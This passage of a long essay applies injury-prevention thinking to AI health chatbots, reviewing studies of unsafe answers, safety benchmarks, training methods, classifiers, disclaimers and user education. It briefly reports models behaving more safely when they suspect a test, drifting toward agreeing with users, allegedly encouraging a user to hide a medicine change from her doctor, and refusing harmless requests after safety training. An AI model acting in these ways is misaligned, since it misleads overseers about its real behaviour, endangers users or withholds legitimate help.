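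The comparison with cars has an important limit, because an airbag inflates whatever the driver thinks, whereas a chatbot mostly produces text, which protects only people who read and heed it. A model that never suggests bromide as a food is near the passive end of Haddon's scale, because it protects even careless readers, while one that suggests bromide with a warning is much nearer the active end. The argument from passive protection therefore supports some changes to the model much better than others. Refusing to answer at all may only send people elsewhere, although it looks like the most passive measure.

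### What the early tests found

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) ran the largest early test by doctors, reported in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*. In late 2024, they asked four chatbots the same 222 questions of the kind people type into search engines, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever. Physicians graded all 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. They called an answer problematic if it fell below what a qualified specialist would write, and unsafe if acting on it could harm the patient.

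The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6 per cent for Claude to 43.2 per cent for Llama, and the share of unsafe answers from 5 per cent for Claude to 13.5 per cent for GPT-4o. Several chatbots advised giving water to infants, which can kill them by upsetting the balance of salts in their blood. Only one physician graded each answer, so a strict or lenient grader could have shifted the figures. Developers have since replaced all four models.

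The pattern of failures is more useful today than the failure rates. The chatbots mostly failed on different questions. All four gave a problematic answer to only nine of the 222 questions, so for each of the other 213, at least one chatbot gave an answer that a physician accepted. Most of the failures were therefore avoidable with the technology of the time. Injury researchers made the same kind of argument about cars when they pointed to designs already on sale that did less damage.

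BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* summarises a study published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. In February 2025, the researchers gave each of five chatbots 50 prompts on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Half of the 250 answers were problematic, meaning that they could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm, and a fifth were highly problematic. The chatbots refused to answer only twice. Open-ended prompts produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers.

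The researchers wrote the prompts to push the chatbots toward misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may overstate how common bad answers are. The method is fair if one reads the results like those of a crash test, which shows how a car behaves in a crash but not how often its owner will have one. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition, which was the subject of the bromide patient's question.

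One reply to both studies is that people make mistakes too. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, a comparison of answers about weight-loss surgery, graders marked 17 per cent of the experts' answers as incorrect and 5 per cent of the chatbots', even though the chatbots included ChatGPT 3.5. The comparison covers only one specialty, but it is a good reason not to assume that the alternative to a chatbot is safe. Even if chatbots are no worse than doctors, there is a case for changing the model if a better design is possible and very many people would benefit from it.

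Newer models make fewer serious errors, at least on easy topics. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports on 44 answers that ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot and Perplexity gave about a wrist injury. Eight contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but the reviewers judged none potentially harmful.

### Accurate answers that leave out the danger

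As the bromide case suggested, counting false statements can miss a dangerous answer. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy, safety and security, includes a question about removing spyware from a device. Most models gave technical instructions without mentioning that suddenly removing spyware can provoke physical violence from the person who installed it. Such an answer could be correct at every step and still lead to the user being seriously injured.

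To avoid this, a model has to notice a physical danger that the user hasn't mentioned. In *From Sports to Safety*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this skill in August 2026 with 2,440 videos of sports accidents and 448 of sport without accidents. On complete videos, the best model signalled a hazard more than 95 per cent of the time but named the direct cause in fewer than half. An AI grader scored the answers, and human reviewers agreed with 94 per cent of its judgments about hazards and 83 per cent of its judgments about causes.

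Qiu and colleagues cite the Haddon matrix, but they use it only to sort causes. Annotators labelled each accident by cause (personal factors, contact between people, equipment or venue), and these categories roughly follow the matrix's columns. Nobody used the cells to look for a measure that would have prevented the accident.

The study also compared two ways of questioning a model at the earliest visible sign of trouble. When asked directly whether there was any danger, the Chinese model Doubao-Seed-1.8 raised the alarm in 88 per cent of both the accident videos and the safe videos, so its alarms did not help distinguish the two. The safe videos were cut off at their most vigorous moment. When asked only what was going on and what deserved attention, the model raised the alarm in 59 per cent of the accident videos and 13 per cent of the safe ones, so an alarm was about four and a half times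 as likely before a real accident.

The easiest way to make a chatbot mention dangers is to instruct it to look for them in every question, but users might then ignore the warnings, much as drivers got round the seat-belt buzzers of 1972. Getting a model to warn users only when there is a danger is harder but more useful.

The newest results suggest that the best current models can often do this. For *DailySafe*, published in November, Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) built 195 everyday conversations of three or four messages, most with photographs. In one, a user cuts raw chicken on a board and later asks about slicing tomatoes on the same board, which looks empty in the new photograph. The risk is apparent only from the earlier messages. A conversation counts as safe only if the model addresses the specific risk, so a general warning or a refusal fails. The table gives results for seven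 of the 16 models. Its last column comes from a second version of the test, in which the model received the whole conversation as a single message.

| Model | Handled the risk safely (%) | Gave useful help (%) | Change in safety with a single message (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.7 | 94.5 | +0.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.5 | 94.5 | −2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83.4 | 85.0 | −1.0 |
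| Kimi-K3 | 72.0 | 77.8 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.0 | 60.5 | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 41.0 | 44.4 | −9.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 2.9 | 3.9 | +0.7 |

Protection varied widely between models from the same company. A user of Claude Sonnet 5 would have gone unprotected in almost half of these conversations, and a user of Claude Opus 5.5 in about one in fourteen. Few people consider this difference when they choose a chatbot, and many use whichever one is free. The result is good evidence that the protection is technically possible and that many users don't have it.

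Part of the difficulty is interpreting the photographs. When Deng and colleagues replaced them with written descriptions, 14 of the 16 models scored higher, one by 30.6 points.

These scores should be treated with some caution. Claude Opus 5.5 graded all the answers, including its own, although GPT-6 Sol's score was so close to Claude's that favouritism can't explain the general level. Some of the cases concern money or digital services, where nobody would be physically hurt. Models may also behave better when they suspect a test, so they may be less careful with real users. In early versions of *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots in a laboratory and a kitchen, models often suspected a test when they met a hazard immediately.

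### Asking before answering

Sometimes no amount of attention is enough, because the decisive fact isn't in the conversation. The most common fault that Draelos and colleagues found was that chatbots failed to ask for missing information. They recorded this fault only where it had spoiled the answer, since almost every chatbot answered immediately without asking anything. One parent asked what to do if a child swallows a penny. The reviewing physician objected that GPT-4o assumed the object was a penny, when the child might have swallowed a button battery, which doctors have to remove urgently.

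A question is worth asking when the answer would change the advice. Advice about giving a child water can be safe at one age and lethal at another, so a chatbot should ask the child's age if the parent hasn't given it. Developers can instruct the model to check for such facts, or reward it during training when it does. Questions delay the advice, so in an emergency the chatbot must give the urgent advice first.

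Asking the user a question is an unusually good measure by Haddon's standards. The user has to reply, so it isn't fully passive, but replying takes much less knowledge than spotting the danger alone. For example, a parent who doesn't know that batteries are dangerous can still check whether one is missing.

Often the user has already supplied the relevant fact in an earlier chat. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found 15,555 conversations about health. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, assessed the safety of each answer and rated about one conversation in five high-risk. For 5,657 of the conversations, the judge rated the answers again with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier chats, and the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage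 points. About a quarter of the conversations first rated safe were now rated unsafe for that particular user.

Fitness advice changed the most, from among the safest topics to among the riskiest. This makes sense because lifting weights is good for most people but can injure someone who has just had surgery. In the high-risk cases Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually disclosed the relevant condition. They conclude that ChatGPT adapted its tone and content to the user, but not its safety behaviour.

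That conclusion may be slightly harsh, because the profile covers everything a person had ever typed, and ChatGPT may not have had access to all of it when it answered. The participants were also paid crowdworkers, and the ratings measure risk, not injuries. Even so, this test is more realistic than any list of invented questions. Its results suggest that a chatbot with a memory could be made safer by checking each piece of advice against the user's known conditions before giving it. The company would then keep more health information about its users, which could be misused.

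### Training a model to mention what it knows

Models often fail to mention a danger that they would describe correctly if asked. Developers usually try to fix this by collecting questions with safe answers and training the model to make similar answers more likely. But the model may learn the wording of the examples without learning to warn about dangers in general, and then fail on a new topic.

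Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, try to train the habit directly. They use two copies of one model. A parent asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. The first copy, the student, sees only this question and writes an answer. The second copy, the teacher, also sees a safety fact, that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes. For each word in the student's answer, the method calculates

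log P(word | question) − log P(word | question and safety fact),

where the first probability comes from the student and the second from the teacher. The difference is large where the student wrote something that a better-informed copy of itself would have been unlikely to write. Training reduces this difference, so the student gradually comes to answer as if someone had reminded it of the fact.

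The test used safety facts from different fields than the training did, so memorised warnings would not help. The method beat ordinary training on two of three small models and matched it on the third. The method can't add knowledge that the model lacks, because the teacher has to behave well once it sees the fact.

One of the three models also became more likely to refuse harmless questions. The tomato example has a related flaw, because the student declined to give the recipe after training, although the teacher's instructions were to help as well as warn. A useful answer would have given the recipe with the tomatoes cut up.

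*InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model list possible harms, work out their consequences, and then write an answer that avoids them. During training, an automatic moderation system scores each final answer for several kinds of harm, and the model's reward is one minus the highest of these scores. A bland refusal would earn almost the maximum reward, so Kim and colleagues also tried a version that reduces the reward for refusing a safe request.

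The full method cut one small model's average harmfulness on harmful requests in medicine, law and finance from 3.12 to 1.22, on a scale from 1 to 5. The same kind of training without the list of harms cut it to 1.62, so most of the gain came from safety training in general. The requests were also openly improper, unlike a question about table salt. Listing harms seems well suited to innocent questions with hidden dangers, but this experiment is only weak evidence that it works for them.

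Add-on training has so far done little for small models on the harder task. Deng and colleagues applied five existing safety methods to two small models, and the best combination handled 13 per cent of the conversations safely. One method almost eliminated useful help. Large models do far better without such additions, which suggests that general ability accounts for much of the difference. If so, people who use small, cheap models will have the weakest protection.

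### Classifiers and age settings

A developer can also add classifiers around the model. A classifier is a program, usually a smaller AI model, that estimates the probability that a piece of text belongs to a category such as self-harm or dangerous chemicals. One classifier can check the user's question before it reaches the model, and another can check the answer before it reaches the user. If the estimate passes a threshold, the product blocks the answer, replaces it or hands the conversation to a more careful model. Because the classifier is separate from the model, it may still flag a harmful answer that a user has gradually persuaded the model to give.

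The threshold is hard to set because dangerous messages are rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. In a million messages, it would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. A gentle response to a flag, such as an extra question or a more careful answer, is therefore often better than blocking.

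Classifiers also can use only the text, so they work best when the subject itself is a warning sign. A question about what can replace chloride doesn't fit any obvious category of harm, and neither does a true answer.

Results in mental health fit this pattern. Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* describes a test of eight chatbots on 16 conditions, using prompts designed to get round the safeguards. Most models' safeguards worked for suicide and self-harm, where the same researchers had earlier found very little protection. On the other conditions, including eating disorders and substance use, the safeguards often failed, and the latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each failed 81 per cent of the time. The test covered whole products, so it can't separate the effect of classifiers from that of training. But it is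 good evidence that companies can improve a safeguard quickly when they decide to, and that they have so far chosen to do so for only a few dangers.

Age-dependent settings apply stricter rules to younger users. The product must first establish the user's age, which it can do by asking, checking a document or estimating from the way the user writes. It can then withhold certain topics, give simpler warnings or involve a parent. Children can lie about their age, document checks reduce privacy, and estimates are sometimes wrong. The settings also help only if the model follows them. In the tests at Northeastern University, chatbots gave harmful information even when the researchers described the user as a minor.

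In AI-mediated injuries, the account holder's age is often not the relevant one. The people in the four cases compared earlier were all adults. When a child is at risk, as with the water, the penny and the tomatoes, an adult is usually typing. The model needs the age of the person who will swallow the item, and an age setting on the parent's account doesn't provide it.

### When the conversation grows long

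A safeguard that works at the start of a conversation may fail later in it. *SAGE* (2025), a framework for testing chatbots in extended conversations, found that safety fell almost linearly as conversations grew longer. Scott Winters alleges this kind of decline.

Such a decline could have two causes. One is accumulation. If every answer has a 2 per cent chance of being unsafe, a conversation of 10 answers has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one unsafe answer, and a conversation of 50 has a 64 per cent chance, even though the model is no worse at the end than at the start. The other is that the model gets worse during the conversation, either losing track of an early fact or increasingly telling the user what they want to hear. The remedy for accumulation is better answers in general, while a model that gets worse needs safeguards that don't depend on the conversation so far.

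The last column of the table shows the effect of giving models the whole conversation at once. If they had failed because the information came in pieces, they should have done better this way. Seven of the 16 did better and nine did worse, and average safety fell by 1.2 points. So splitting a task over three or four messages does little damage in itself, but we can't conclude much from this about conversations as long as Wan's.

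Training can reduce a model's drift toward agreement, at least in a small test. Han and colleagues used their two-copy method on multiple-choice questions in which the user insists on a wrong answer. Models adopted the wrong answer 15.4 per cent of the time before training and 8.1 per cent after it. In this test, a stranger pressed the model only once. A lonely person who has treated the chatbot as a friend for two years exerts a different kind of pressure, and nobody has yet shown that the training works against it.

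A more promising safeguard for long conversations would be to have a second model, which has taken no part in the conversation, read it from time to time and look for plans that endanger the user, such as stopping a medicine without telling the doctor. The second model would have no habit of agreeing with this user. It would also catch dangers that build up over many messages, none of which would trigger a classifier alone. This proposal is untested, and users may reasonably object to a system that rereads their private conversations. But it would work without any effort from them when they may be least able to protect themselves.

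### When the product changes overnight

Changes to the model are attractive because they can be made quickly, but that speed also makes them hard to rely on. A car keeps the steering column it was sold with, but a company can replace the model behind its chatbot between one question and the next. While Draelos and colleagues were collecting answers, Meta switched the model on its website from Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1, so 15 of the answers came from one version and 207 from the other. If a user has learned over months what a chatbot is good at, that knowledge may not apply to the new model.

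New versions of a model are not always safer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the models behind 14,420 of the conversations in their study. The share of high-risk conversations rose with each version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. They suggest that newer models may refuse less, keep people in longer conversations and be more geared towards helping.

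Part of the rise may come from the method. Each conversation received the score of its worst answer, so if newer models produce longer conversations, the greater number of answers would be enough to raise the share. Users would be no safer, but the individual answers would not necessarily have become worse. The finding also conflicts with results on DailySafe, where GPT-6 Sol handled 92.5 per cent of cases safely and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 81.7 per cent. Both could be true, since a model can improve on the dangers that testers think of and still do badly on what people really ask.

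In the early 1970s, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety put 1970 and 1971 cars of the same brands through identical low-speed crashes and found that the newer cars cost much more to repair, which buyers could hardly have guessed in the showroom. The Regulatory Review proposes a similar body for AI and other new technologies. It would test products, publish the results in terms the public understands, and keep making the tests harder.

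For chatbots, such a body would have to repeat its tests with every release and include long conversations and real users' questions as well as single prompts. It would have to keep some test cases secret so that developers could not train models on the answers. It would also need developers to announce each change because, unlike a crash-tested car model, a chatbot can be altered the day after it passes.

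## The case for prevention through the user

A company can change its chatbot quickly, but the user still decides whether to act on an answer, and measures aimed at the user try to improve that decision. These measures are mostly active protection, which Haddon distrusted, but their supporters have good reasons to want them, and a few have worked.

### Why the user matters

Only the user knows the whole situation. In the bromide case, the man knew he meant to eat the replacement for chloride, but ChatGPT may not have had that information. A better chatbot would have prompted him for his purpose, but it would still have had only the information he chose to type.

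Developers add that nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose tool. The fact that bromide can replace chloride is useful in a chemistry class and dangerous in a kitchen, and a company can't attach a warning about every misuse to every true sentence. It can, however, tell people what the tool is for. AP reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their health features as no substitute for professional care and say that people shouldn't use them for diagnosis. (Whether such terms shift legal responsibility is a separate question.)

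Informing users also respects their freedom more than blocking the answer does. Adults may climb mountains and refuse treatment, and many would resent a chatbot that withheld facts about their own bodies for their own good. This argument is strongest when the person understands the danger. Someone who doesn't know that bromide is poisonous hasn't chosen to risk poisoning, so respecting the man's choices would have required warning him.

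The most practical argument is that people already use chatbots for health and need help now. The health policy organisation KFF polled 1,343 American adults for *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) and found that 32 per cent had asked a chatbot about health in the past year. In a second KFF poll (2026), 29 per cent said they did so at least monthly, up from 17 per cent two years earlier. Some have few alternatives. In the first poll, 19 per cent of those who had asked AI about health gave the cost of seeing a professional as a major reason, as did 32 per cent of those with incomes under $40,000.

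In *Building The Health Chatbot Users' Guide*, a letter in the journal *Nature Health*, Khair, Kale and colleagues (2026) propose to help these people directly. DHInsights quotes the team calling the use of chatbots for health "a major gap in health policy". According to the University of Birmingham's *World-first safety guide for public use of AI health chatbots*, the guide will take a neutral approach based on harm reduction, which means making chatbots safer for people who will use them anyway. Joseph Alderman, the project's lead author, wants to "meet the public where they are". Members of the public help to direct the work so that people of any age or reading level can use the guide. The team was still inviting contributions when it announced the project in February 2026, so for now the guide can only be judged by evidence on similar measures.

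### How well people use a chatbot's advice

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) measured how much the user matters. They randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to work through medical scenarios with one of three AI models or with whatever sources they would normally use. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, which was no better than the control group. The models chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance, in 56.3 per cent of cases, and the people using them did so in fewer than 44.2 per cent. Users often left out important details, and some passed over a correct suggestion.

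The scenarios were invented, and the models, which included GPT-4o, are now old. Still, the 60-point gap is a strong reason to pay attention to users, since a chatbot can pass a medical test and still fail to help the public. It is a weaker reason to teach them, because a model that asked better questions might close much of the gap.

Besides missing good advice, users may accept bad advice, though they can often tell the two apart. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people assessed 15 short chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. Between 62 and 87 per cent of them judged each correct answer accurate, compared with 11 to 36 per cent for each wrong answer. The researchers decided which answers were correct themselves, without consulting a clinician. The 300 participants in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar,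 Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) were less discerning. They rated AI answers that physicians considered inaccurate about as highly as doctors' answers, and were inclined to follow the inaccurate advice.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether psychology undergraduates learn from experience whether to trust a chatbot. Each student answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for a particular answer. The model was right on all of the first four questions for some students and wrong on all four for others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded how often students switched to its answer.

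| Fifth question | Did students learn the right answer after each discussion? | Switched, if the assistant had always been right (%) | Switched, if it had always been wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95 | 61 |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90 | 89 |
| One the student was sure about, and right | Yes | 67 | 21 |
| One the student was sure about, and right | No | 38 | 48 |

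Students who learned the right answers came to trust a bad assistant less. Those who didn't learn them were about as easy to persuade after four wrong answers as after four right ones. The gap between 38 and 48 per cent is small enough to be chance. The instructions had warned every student in the first two experiments that the assistant might be wrong and asked them to think critically, so the warning alone did not protect them.

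An ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to mislead, and the students had nothing at stake, so these rates probably overstate what happens with health advice. The finding about feedback is more worrying, because feedback on health advice is often late and hard to interpret. The bromide patient, for example, developed acne, tiredness and paranoia, and blamed his neighbour.

### Warnings and disclaimers

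A disclaimer tells the user that the AI is not a doctor or may be mistaken. It is easy to add and might lead people to check before they act, but models now rarely add one unprompted. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested models released from 2022 to 2025 on 500 commonly searched medical questions, asking each question three times. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent for models released in 2022 to 12.4 per cent for 2023, 7.5 per cent for 2024 and 0.97 per cent for 2025.

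This decline is less alarming than it looks. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, although such advice is arguably more useful than one. They also queried the models directly, so they would have missed any notice a company displays around the chat on its website. The old disclaimers were also badly distributed. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7 per cent of its answers on mental health but only 0.3 per cent of those on medication safety, the subject of Bowen Wan's question.

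Sharma and colleagues want developers to put a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapt it to how serious the case is. There is little evidence that a standard disclaimer would help. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, randomly assigned 603 American adults to six groups. Some read a misleading AI-written article on economics, followed by ChatGPT's notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The notice had no significant effect on how far the article influenced their reasoning. A longer passage explaining why AI makes errors lowered people's general trust in AI, but they relied on this article about as much as before.

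In a second experiment, correcting the article's specific claims did reduce its influence, and combining the correction with the longer passage removed it. The researchers chose economics partly to avoid spreading harmful health claims, so the results may not apply to a person in pain who wants an answer. In Denecke and Gabarron's health survey, people were more willing to seek a second opinion when answers included disclaimers, but only in some scenarios. The survey's design can't separate the effect of the disclaimer from the effects of other differences between the answers.

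One likely reason for the weak results is that a notice under every answer can't help anyone pick out the bad ones. At best it makes people more suspicious of everything, including correct advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on how to display AI advice, in which the AI was right three-quarters of the time. With the plainest display, people rejected 44 per cent of the wrong advice but also 32 per cent of the correct advice. With the richest display, those figures were 35 and 23 per cent. So for every 100 pieces of advice, people using the plain display avoided about two more errors but rejected about seven more good answers. Rejecting a good answer can injure someone too, for example if the advice is to go to hospital.

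Specific warnings have a better record. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on individual AI-made images modestly reduced belief in the claims the images implied, by between a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation. The equivalent for health advice would be a warning that sodium bromide is poisonous to eat, which requires the developer to know which answers are dangerous. The most promising warnings therefore depend on a better model as well as on the user reading them.

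### Asking and checking

Guides can also teach people how to question a chatbot. The New York Times' *Five tips when consulting ‘Dr’ ChatGPT* (2025) includes typical advice, such as asking the chatbot to criticise its first answer and checking the result against a reputable source and with a doctor. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues more broadly for teaching people what AI systems can and can't do. It suggests giving the public simple summaries of how well models perform, since a score of 85 per cent on a technical test means little to most people.

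This seems sensible, but asking good questions takes knowledge that people in need of advice often lack. In focus groups for *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), even a public health director doubted that they knew enough "to ask the right questions". Follow-up questions alone may also achieve little. In a small study reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who asked ChatGPT follow-up questions corrected their answer in only 3 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, mostly without a change in the answer.

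A more specific lesson is to avoid building a mistake into the question. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank items in survival exercises, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Users' errors carried over into the assistant's answers and made both the advice and the final rankings worse. Training in prompt writing reduced the direct copying of wrong rankings but did not stop errors from spreading. The bromide patient may have made this mistake. If he asked only what could replace chloride, his question assumed that giving up chloride was a good idea.

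Checking sources can also mislead users. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), AI help raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But when the AI gave wrong advice to physicians who had first answered correctly, they resisted it only 65 per cent of the time. They did so 92 per cent of the time when the advice came without a source that seemed to support it, and 35 per cent when it came with one. If a plausible citation can mislead doctors, it can probably mislead patients too. A guide should therefore tell people to look for an independent source instead of following the chatbot's own links.

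Teaching changes some habits. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a chatbot for science, at least in the short term. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people who played the part of a model in training rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for 133 people who hadn't. But a higher self-rating doesn't show that people behave more safely. Denecke and Gabarron found no link between people's self-rated health literacy and their trust in the chatbot's advice. In KFF's second poll, which didn't test people's actual ability, 69 per cent of those who ask AI about health at least monthly said they felt able to tell true answers from false, compared with 51 per cent of those who rarely or never do.

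### A pause and a second opinion

A pause before a risky act gives a person time to reconsider and someone else a chance to notice. A chatbot could suggest waiting a day before changing a medicine, or ask the user to write down what could go wrong. Psychologists call such features cognitive forcing functions, because they make people think before accepting a suggestion.

The closest evidence comes from a study of nutrition decisions, one of several experiments on wrong AI advice tabulated in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports that people accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions with forcing functions, such as having to decide before seeing the suggestion, than with explanations. People liked the most effective versions least, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy thinking hard. Jones and colleagues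 similarly found that the students who best resisted the misleading assistant scored high on the same trait. Forcing functions may therefore be most helpful to people who are already better at resisting wrong advice.

Nobody seems to have tested telling users to pause before a physical act that a chatbot has suggested. The pause should apply only to acts that can wait. Telling Scott Winters to think it over for a day would have added to the delay he blames for his injury.

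A second opinion is more promising because it can supply, before any harm occurs, the feedback that Jones's students needed. A pharmacist could have told the bromide patient within a minute not to eat bromide. Chatbots can make such conversations easier. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial that Google's health app offered to 5,960 American adults. The trial compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment. Users of the special versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated all three versions similarly safe. The trial measured how people felt immediately after the chat, so it can't show whether their appointments went better or anyone avoided harm.

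*Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a hospital experiment that goes further by building the chatbot into the appointment system. Patients receive a link immediately after booking, on average a day before they see the doctor, and the chatbot constantly reminds them that the doctor's recommendations come first. The reminder is more likely to work here than on a general chatbot because the patient already has an appointment.

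In KFF's first poll, 42 per cent of those who had asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a professional, nor did 58 per cent of those who had asked about their mental health. Some had no need to, and others had no doctor to ask. Relatives can help for free, but only if they know what is going on. According to Wan's parents, ChatGPT encouraged her to hide the change from her doctor. A simple rule for a users' guide would be to treat any advice to keep a health decision secret as a reason to tell someone.

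### What teaching has achieved in injury prevention

Injury researchers have worked for decades on the same problem in homes and on roads. Kendrick, Young and colleagues (2012), in *Home safety education and provision of safety equipment for injury prevention*, reviewed trials of teaching families about home safety. The review covered 98 studies and more than two million people, according to *Unsafe storage of household medicines*, which summarises it. Face-to-face teaching multiplied the odds that a family stored medicines safely by 1.53, and the odds that it kept a poison centre's number to hand by 3.30. If half of families did each of these things without teaching, about 60 per cent would store medicines safely with it and 77 per cent would have the number. Teaching had a larger effect on keeping the number to hand, which a family has to arrange only once.

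The effect on injuries is less clear. Kendrick and colleagues point to two large studies with conflicting results. A clinic-based study gave families safety equipment and did not reduce injuries, while a school-based study taught children without giving them equipment, and injuries fell. Education alone can therefore work, and adding a product doesn't guarantee success. *Health outcomes related to the provision of free, tangible goods* covers six studies of free safety equipment, most of which also included teaching. All eight statistically significant results favoured the groups that did not receive the equipment. The original researchers suspected that families seldom used it, which could explain the lack of benefit but not why the groups without equipment did better.

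Bicycle helmet programmes show that education can change behaviour, but only to a degree. According to a review cited in *Pediatric bicycle-related head injuries*, education raised helmet use from 15 per cent to over 50 per cent, but had the least effect on low-income families. Subsidies in one programme raised ownership among low-income pupils from 10 to 47 per cent, but only 18 per cent of them wore helmets, compared with 19 per cent in similar areas without the subsidy. Another campaign, described in *Changing the Culture*, did not address the cost of helmets. More students said they would wear a helmet if they had one, but use did not rise significantly.

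Laws have done better. *Bike helmets prevent pediatric head injury in serious bicycle crashes* cites good evidence that helmet laws increase helmet use and reduce head injuries across whole populations. Researchers widely recommend combining laws with education, but *Electric Scooter and Electric Bicycle Injuries in Children and Adolescents* points out that no study of those vehicles has compared education alone with education plus a law. The combination is probably better, because a law gives people a reason to act and teaching tells them how. Safer design also depends on teaching people. *GIS and Injury Prevention and Control* notes that experts considered smoke alarms a cure-all until continuing deaths showed that people also had to learn to test the batteries.

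Measures aimed at users have worked when someone taught people in person, the task was simple and learners soon found out whether they were right, so the claim that such measures are weak is too broad. However, a notice on a screen has none of these three advantages.

Whether such measures reach the people at greatest risk depends on how they are delivered. Kendrick and colleagues found no consistent evidence that home safety education worked less well for families at greater risk. Much of that teaching was face to face, which lets a health visitor adapt it to the family. Campaigns appear to do worse. *20 Years of Research on Socioeconomic Inequality and Children's—Unintentional Injuries* describes British programmes to install smoke alarms in poor areas, none of which reduced injuries as intended, even with subsidies. Better housing and safer streets did more to narrow the gap between rich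 and poor.

A written guide is closer to a campaign than to a home visit. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a national survey from two decades ago in which 36 per cent of American adults had basic or lower health literacy. Many of them would struggle with a long document. People whose judgment is failing are harder to reach, and even a perfect guide would probably not have helped the bromide patient once he was paranoid, or the New Jersey man who set out to meet a chatbot.

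The guide's team could find out whom it helps before publishing it. They could give the guide to half of a group that includes people with little schooling and people who can't afford a doctor, have a chatbot offer everyone some harmless but wrong advice, and count how many in each half follow the advice.

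## The case for prevention in the environment

A user who believes a bad answer still needs the means to act on it. If nobody had sold the bromide patient sodium bromide, he could not have eaten it for three months, however convincing the text he had read. The same obstacle would have protected someone who got the idea from a forum, a magazine or a friend. A safer version of one chatbot protects only the people who use it, but when a shop stops selling a product, it protects all its customers, including those who rely on cheap or outdated models, and nobody has to foresee what they will discuss with a chatbot.

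There is good evidence that such barriers can work. None of it comes from studies of AI advice, and most of it concerns suicide, so it applies to chatbot users only indirectly.

### How bromide left the medicine cupboard

Doctors and druggists began supplying bromide salts in 1857. By 1938 only aspirin outsold them in the United States, according to *Bromism*, a chapter from a RAND review of illnesses in Gulf War veterans. Psychiatric hospitals then found that many of their patients had bromism (bromide poisoning) instead of the mental illness they had been diagnosed with.

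Nobody knows exactly how many psychiatric admissions bromide caused. The case report's figure of up to 8 per cent may be too high. *Unexplained Bromide Toxicity Presenting as Hyperchloremia and a Negative Anion Gap* gives the same figure for the share of patients with raised bromide in their blood. Some of these patients would have been in hospital anyway, because bromide's main customers were anxious and sleepless people. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 10 per cent and notes that well-documented figures are hard to find.

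Doctors asked for controls long before regulators imposed them. *Bromide Intoxication and Quantitative Determination in Serum*, a 1957 article, called for a ban on sales without a prescription. Requiring a prescription would not have been a complete safeguard, though. The RAND chapter quotes a doctor who found in 1973 that family doctors almost never recognised bromism, even though they had supplied the bromide in four of six cases.

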